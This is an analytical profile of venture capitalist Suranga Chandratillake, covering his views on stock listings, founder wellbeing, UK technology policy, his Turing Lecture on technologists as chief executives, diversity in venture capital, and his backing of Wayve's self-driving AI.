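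Chandratillake told Kenward that companies that list on a stock exchange tend to last longer and have more effect on society than those that sell themselves. In 2023 he compared a listing to another funding round, a "series IPO", in which the company raises money to grow further. He does not regard it as the end of the investment. A founder may leave when the company lists or stay for many years.

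He had run a London-listed company himself and saw advantages in it, but he thought London had never suited most technology companies. Many felt undervalued there. He considered this a little unfair, but agreed that they were better off on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. His example was Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, which left the London market when a foreign buyer acquired it in 2016. The government could have blocked the sale, but he would have preferred a stock market that valued Arm highly enough for its board to reject the offer.

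His own investments have mostly ended in sales, which he likes less than listings. Every exit on the January 2025 list that the profile gives details for was a sale, and Contentful has since agreed to be sold. Funnel, a Swedish marketing-data company whose board he sat on, raised $66 million in 2021 ahead of a planned listing in Stockholm, but the profile does not mention a listing.

By June 2026, he was putting more weight on what Europe had already achieved. Balderton launched Built in Europe, an advertising campaign in five cities with more than 100 founders and a website listing jobs at 1,000 start-ups. In Balderton's *Revolut, Mistral AI, Wayve and more than 100 other European founders*, Chandratillake complained that discussion of European technology had focused for too long on what needed to change, and he wanted to move it "from potential to proof". Balderton's *The story behind ‘Built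 in Europe’* accepts that conditions for founders could still improve, so he may not have changed his mind about late-stage money or London. The campaign also promoted companies in which Balderton owns shares, including Wayve and Revolut.

### Founders' wellbeing

Chandratillake has become one of the firm's main voices on how hard founders work. In July 2023, Balderton began offering the founders it backs executive coaching, a six-month health programme run by clinicians, and small groups in which chief executives discuss their problems. The model was professional sport, where athletes plan their rest so that they can perform well in competition. He argued that founders, who may run a company for a decade or more, should do the same.

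He drew on his own time at blinkx. According to Balderton's *Start up founders under greater pressure than ever*, he said he had quit as chief executive at 35 because he was burned out after ten years in the role. Ten years is too long. He held the role for seven years according to Kenward's timeline, and eight according to Balderton's own profile. The wellbeing announcement also wrongly describes blinkx as listed on Nasdaq. In 2012 he had given different reasons for the move, saying that the company needed broader management skills and that he preferred new products. The explanations are compatible, and he may have found it easier to talk about burnout once he had left the company.

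Balderton surveyed 230 founders for the launch. While 83% thought that working more hours eventually brought diminishing returns, 57% still worked long hours most or almost all of the time. Just over half (51%) said that investors and board members pressed entrepreneurs to always be available. In the following year's survey, which the firm described in *The business case for founder wellbeing*, only 33% of founders often turned to their investors for professional support. That is understandable, since an investor on the board may have a say in whether the founder keeps the job.

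The firm called the effect of wellbeing on business results "clearly proven", which goes further than its evidence supports. It found the 2023 respondents through its own contacts and LinkedIn, and asked for their opinions without measuring how their companies performed. More than 100 founders had used the programme by 2024. One was Tim Guilliams, the chief executive of Healx, who said he had been at 20–25% of his energy before the programme and had since stayed at about 85%. To find out whether the programme also helps companies, Balderton would have to compare the results of participants' companies with those of similar companies whose founders did not take part.

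## What part has he played in UK technology policy, and what has he argued in public?

In September 2017, Chandratillake joined the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK Prime Minister directly but has no power to make policy. The council takes a medium- to long-term view of questions that cut across government departments, such as how to keep research strong, train enough scientists and engineers, and turn inventions into economic growth.

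### A venture capitalist on the council

Theresa May, then Prime Minister, appointed Chandratillake to the Council for Science and Technology along with four professors: a historian, a plant biologist, a chemical engineer and a specialist in how governments oversee innovation. The UK government's *New members of the Council for Science and Technology confirmed* also lists the existing members, including Mike Lynch, his old boss at Autonomy, who by then had founded the investment firm Invoke Capital. Anne Glover, the chief executive of Amadeus Capital Partners, was also a member, so Chandratillake was not the only venture capitalist on the council.

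A speaker biography for London Tech Week, *Suranga Chandratillake*, dates his council membership from 2017 to 2024. Speakers or their firms usually supply such biographies, but he was certainly still a member in January 2023, when he talked to Lewin about it. The council issues its advice in its own name, so any one member's influence is hard to trace.

Lewin asked Chandratillake whether Britain would use its freedom after Brexit to regulate more quickly. He answered that government moved "incredibly slowly" and then changed things overnight, which he found frustrating. His example was the global talent visa, which lets leading or promising people in fields such as technology work in Britain without a job offer. He said it had taken four or five years of effort and that many Balderton companies were now using it. He did not say what part he or the council had played.

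After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Chandratillake said on London South East's *Investing Matters Podcast, Episode 38, Suranga Chandratillake* that the British and American authorities had moved very fast and done a fantastic job of containing the damage.

He disagreed with the common complaint that universities take too much of what their researchers invent. He told Lewin that a computer scientist at Cambridge could leave with all the intellectual property. He was more critical of British universities' fundraising. He sat on an advisory board for Cambridge's endowment, and thought British universities had raised only a small fraction of what their alumni might give.

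### The Royal Academy of Engineering and his honours

Chandratillake has served on the Royal Academy of Engineering's Enterprise Committee and is a mentor at its Enterprise Hub, which helps engineers start and grow companies. In the Academy's *Suranga Chandratillake FREng*, he says mentoring matters because technology companies with the potential to grow fast need guidance from people who have done it before.

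He has received four main honours:

| Honour | Year | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Young Global Leader, World Economic Forum | 2009 | Promising leaders under 40, in business and other fields |
| Silver Medal, Royal Academy of Engineering | 2012 | An engineer's personal contribution to a commercial success, in the earlier part of a career |
| Fellowship of the Academy | 2012 | Distinction in engineering |
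| OBE, New Year Honours | 2018 | Services to engineering and technology |

The better date for the fellowship is 2012, which both the Academy's and the government's biographies of Chandratillake give, although Kenward's timeline in Ingenia gives 2013. He received the first three honours while he was at blinkx, before Edelman published allegations about its adware.

### The boffin fallacy

The British Computer Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology invited Chandratillake to give their 2013 Turing Lecture, which is usually a technical talk. He chose to talk about why so few British technologists (engineers, scientists and programmers) run companies. He gave the lecture that February in London, Manchester, Cardiff and Glasgow.

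His target was a remark by Alan Sugar, the businessman who presents the television programme *The Apprentice*, that he had never met an engineer who could turn his hand to business. Chandratillake thought many people in Britain believed this, including engineers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Business increasingly depends on numbers. Marketing is a matter of statistics, and finance a matter of modelling.
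2. Degrees in science and engineering teach people to be quantitative, rigorous and analytical.
3. Technologists therefore already have much of what a chief executive needs.
4. In the United States they often take the job, but in Britain they seldom do.
5. The difference must lie in what people believe about technologists, and in what technologists have come to believe about themselves.

Chandratillake concluded that Britain fails to get the full benefit from its inventions because the inventors leave the business to somebody else.

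His favourite demonstration used discounted cash flow, the method the bank's analysts had used to value blinkx. Most of his listeners had never heard of it. But in *How to build a technology company and take it to market*, the published version of the lecture, he reported that every audience worked it out from first principles in about five minutes. In *Boffin Fallacy*, an article for The Engineer, he cited C.P. Snow's 1959 lecture on the two cultures. Snow had found that literary people could not state the second law of thermodynamics and were rather proud of it, and Chandratillake thought technologists could be just as proud of knowing nothing about business.

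The demonstration is good evidence that technologists can learn the mathematics of finance quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can run a company, which also involves hiring, selling and settling arguments. In the lecture, he extended the case to managing people by comparing an organisation's structure with the architecture of a computer system. Someone who attended in Manchester wrote a generally enthusiastic blog post, *Technologists are good for business* (2013), but found that comparison a stretch.

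### Do technologists make better chief executives?

In an article for HuffPost UK, Chandratillake listed technologists who had built huge American companies: Bill Gates, Larry Ellison, Eric Schmidt, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. His British examples were James Dyson, Warren East and Mike Lynch. These examples are enough to refute Sugar, but they can't show that technologists do better than other people, because they leave out all the technologists whose companies failed.

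They are also weak evidence for the value of a technical degree. Gates, Ellison and Zuckerberg left university without one, and Dyson trained in design. Schmidt and East had technical training, but neither founded the company he is best known for running. Google hired Schmidt because its young founders needed an experienced manager.

Chandratillake also mentioned that 15% of the companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had engineers on their boards. This is also evidence against Sugar's view, but board members do not necessarily run anything, and the figure implies that the other 85% had no engineers on their boards.

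His strongest claim was that, according to data, founders with technical backgrounds do better as chief executives than hired businesspeople. He made it in the lecture and in both articles without naming a study. Any such comparison would have the same problem as Balderton's research on founders, which is that a founder may stay because the company is succeeding. A fair test would compare companies in similar condition, some that kept their founders and some that replaced them. It would also have to separate the effect of being a founder from that of being a technologist.

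His own career only partly supports his argument. He ran blinkx until it was profitable, but he had Autonomy's specialists to advise him, and few engineers get that kind of help. The Manchester blogger similarly argued that most people will never have the chance to run a small company with a unique technology. Seven months before the lecture, Chandratillake had also handed over the running of blinkx, saying it needed a broader set of management skills.

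So the lecture supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew, namely that a capable technologist with good advisers can learn to run a company and shouldn't turn the job down for lack of a business degree. In the HuffPost article he widened the claim to anyone with a numerate background, "whether they self-identify as technologists or businesspeople", which would include accountants and economists.

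He also seems to have changed his mind about the cause of Britain's shortage of entrepreneurs. In the Engineer article, he denied that it had anything to do with skills or the economic environment. Ten years later, on the podcast, he said that building a company was slower in Europe than in Silicon Valley because there were fewer experienced people to ask, and he worried about the shortage of late-stage money. He also thought the number of people wanting to start companies had exploded. If he was right, belief was a smaller obstacle in 2023 than in 2013, and the environment mattered more than he had said in the article.

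### Who gets into venture capital

Chandratillake has made a related argument about women and ethnic minorities. On the podcast, he said that women and immigrants had long started businesses, often because employers would not give them the jobs they wanted. He called the share of technology companies founded by women "dismal" and said it was even smaller among the companies that firms like his own funded.

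He sat on the board of Diversity VC, an organisation launched in 2017 to widen entry to venture capital. Its Future VC programme places people from less usual backgrounds in paid six-month internships at venture capital firms. He estimated that it places about 50 or 60 people a year. In the 2021 group, 47% were women, 49% came from ethnic minorities and 20% were the first in their family to go to university. He told Lewin that before the programme, most interns had been somebody's son or daughter, "generally son".

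Internships do not change who makes the investments, at least not for many years. When Lewin interviewed Chandratillake, Balderton had one female partner and seven male investment partners. Chandratillake said the firm had hoped to find more diverse senior people among bankers and start-up managers, but that random bankers often made poor investors and start-up managers were almost as bad, if not worse, especially on gender.

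### AI and self-driving cars

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI famous, Chandratillake said on the podcast that it could become a huge new market, in which computers might do, or help with, boring, repetitive and expensive work. He would not predict whether the profits would go to companies building the underlying models or to those building products on top of them. He said he had a theory, but that nobody's theory was worth much yet, so he preferred to back founders who could adapt.

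That is a sensible position for an investor who can spread his risk, but it is less helpful to a government. If most of the profit goes to the model builders, Europe could have hundreds of successful AI start-ups and still depend on a few American or Chinese suppliers.

He has been much more definite about Wayve, the self-driving company where he sits on the board. According to Fortune (2024), earlier self-driving systems used several small AI models for separate jobs, such as identifying objects, and combined them through complicated hand-written rules. Wayve instead trains a single system to go from what the sensors detect to how the car should move. When the company announced its funding round in May 2024, Chandratillake argued in Balderton's *Wayve Raises Over $1 Billion to develop embodied AI products* that this kind of "embodied" AI was the next big frontier and would bring machine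 intelligence into the physical world, while large language models were confined to a screen. He called Wayve the global leader in the field and "a singularly important company for Europe".

Some evidence supports his view of the technology. In 2025, Wayve tested one driving model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without adjusting it for each city, and in 219 of them it had no earlier local data. The company's announcement, Wayve (2026), omits how often a human driver had to take over, which would be a better measure of how well the model drove.

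Whether Wayve leads the world depends on the measure. When Chandratillake made his claim, Waymo, Google's sister company, was already carrying paying passengers in cars with no driver. Wayve planned its first commercial trials, with Uber in London, for 2026. Chandratillake has himself warned that value tends to leave with foreign investors, so Wayve's importance to Europe also depends partly on who owns it. SoftBank, a Japanese company, led the 2024 funding round. Balderton co-led the next with SoftBank and the American firm Eclipse, and the state-owned British Business Bank also invested.

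### Is Britain good at regulating technology?

In a podcast recorded in November 2024, Chandratillake called policy on autonomous vehicles the perfect example of the UK's regulatory strengths, according to UKTN's summary, *Why more unicorns shouldn’t be Britain’s end goal*. Parliament had passed the Automated Vehicles Act six months earlier. Computer Weekly's *Government jumps on Wayve self-drive funding boost*, published while the Act was still a bill, reported that it would require self-driving vehicles to pass safety tests before using the roads and make clear who is liable. The Act lets companies plan around one set of national rules.

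Wayve makes the same case. In City AM's *Wayve*, a company representative named Fisher said that Britain was the first country with a nationwide structure for getting such vehicles on the road. That is debatable, since Germany passed a national law on driverless vehicles in 2021. Both Wayve and Balderton stand to gain from the British rules. The two-year gap between the Act and the planned London trials fits Chandratillake's earlier complaint about slow government better than his praise.

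In the same podcast he questioned whether Britain should make more unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) its main aim, and whether it was fair to say that it underperformed the United States in funding. He also thought the new Labour government's first budget was less bad for entrepreneurs than it looked.

Others in the industry are less relaxed. Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, appeared with him at London Tech Week in 2025 on a panel about how Europe could compete, which CoreWeave recorded. Villig said that Bolt raised 80% of its funding in the United States and that companies avoided listing in Europe partly because of aversion to risk, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *London Tech Week*. *Europe should be a global AI leader given its talent pool* (Lake, 2025) reported a similar worry from a Fortune conference, that Europe has the people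 to lead in AI but has trouble keeping the companies.

Adam French, a partner at the venture capital firm Antler, went further in City AM's *London Tech Week was ‘complacency in conference form’*. He accused politicians and industry leaders of celebrating investment announcements and AI infrastructure plans while neglecting what stops start-ups from becoming global companies. He was criticising the event, not Chandratillake, but the point applies to any argument for British strength that rests on one well-funded company.

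### The EU's AI Act

Chandratillake has no known public position on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. His firm has published a guide to AI regulation for founders, but the article introducing it is by Elodie Broad, Balderton's head of impact and ESG (environmental, social and governance). Broad argued that rules would nearly always lag behind the technology, so founders should build responsibly from the first day rather than try to fix a finished product later. The article is dated 15 July 2026 and describes the guide as launched that month. Both may be older, since the article describes the first wave of AI regulation as only just taking effect, and the AI Act, which applies in stages, came into force in 2024.

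In June 2025, close to 30 founders and investors asked the EU to pause its AI Act, arguing that large companies could afford to comply while start-ups might leave Europe. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) does not name Chandratillake among the signatories.
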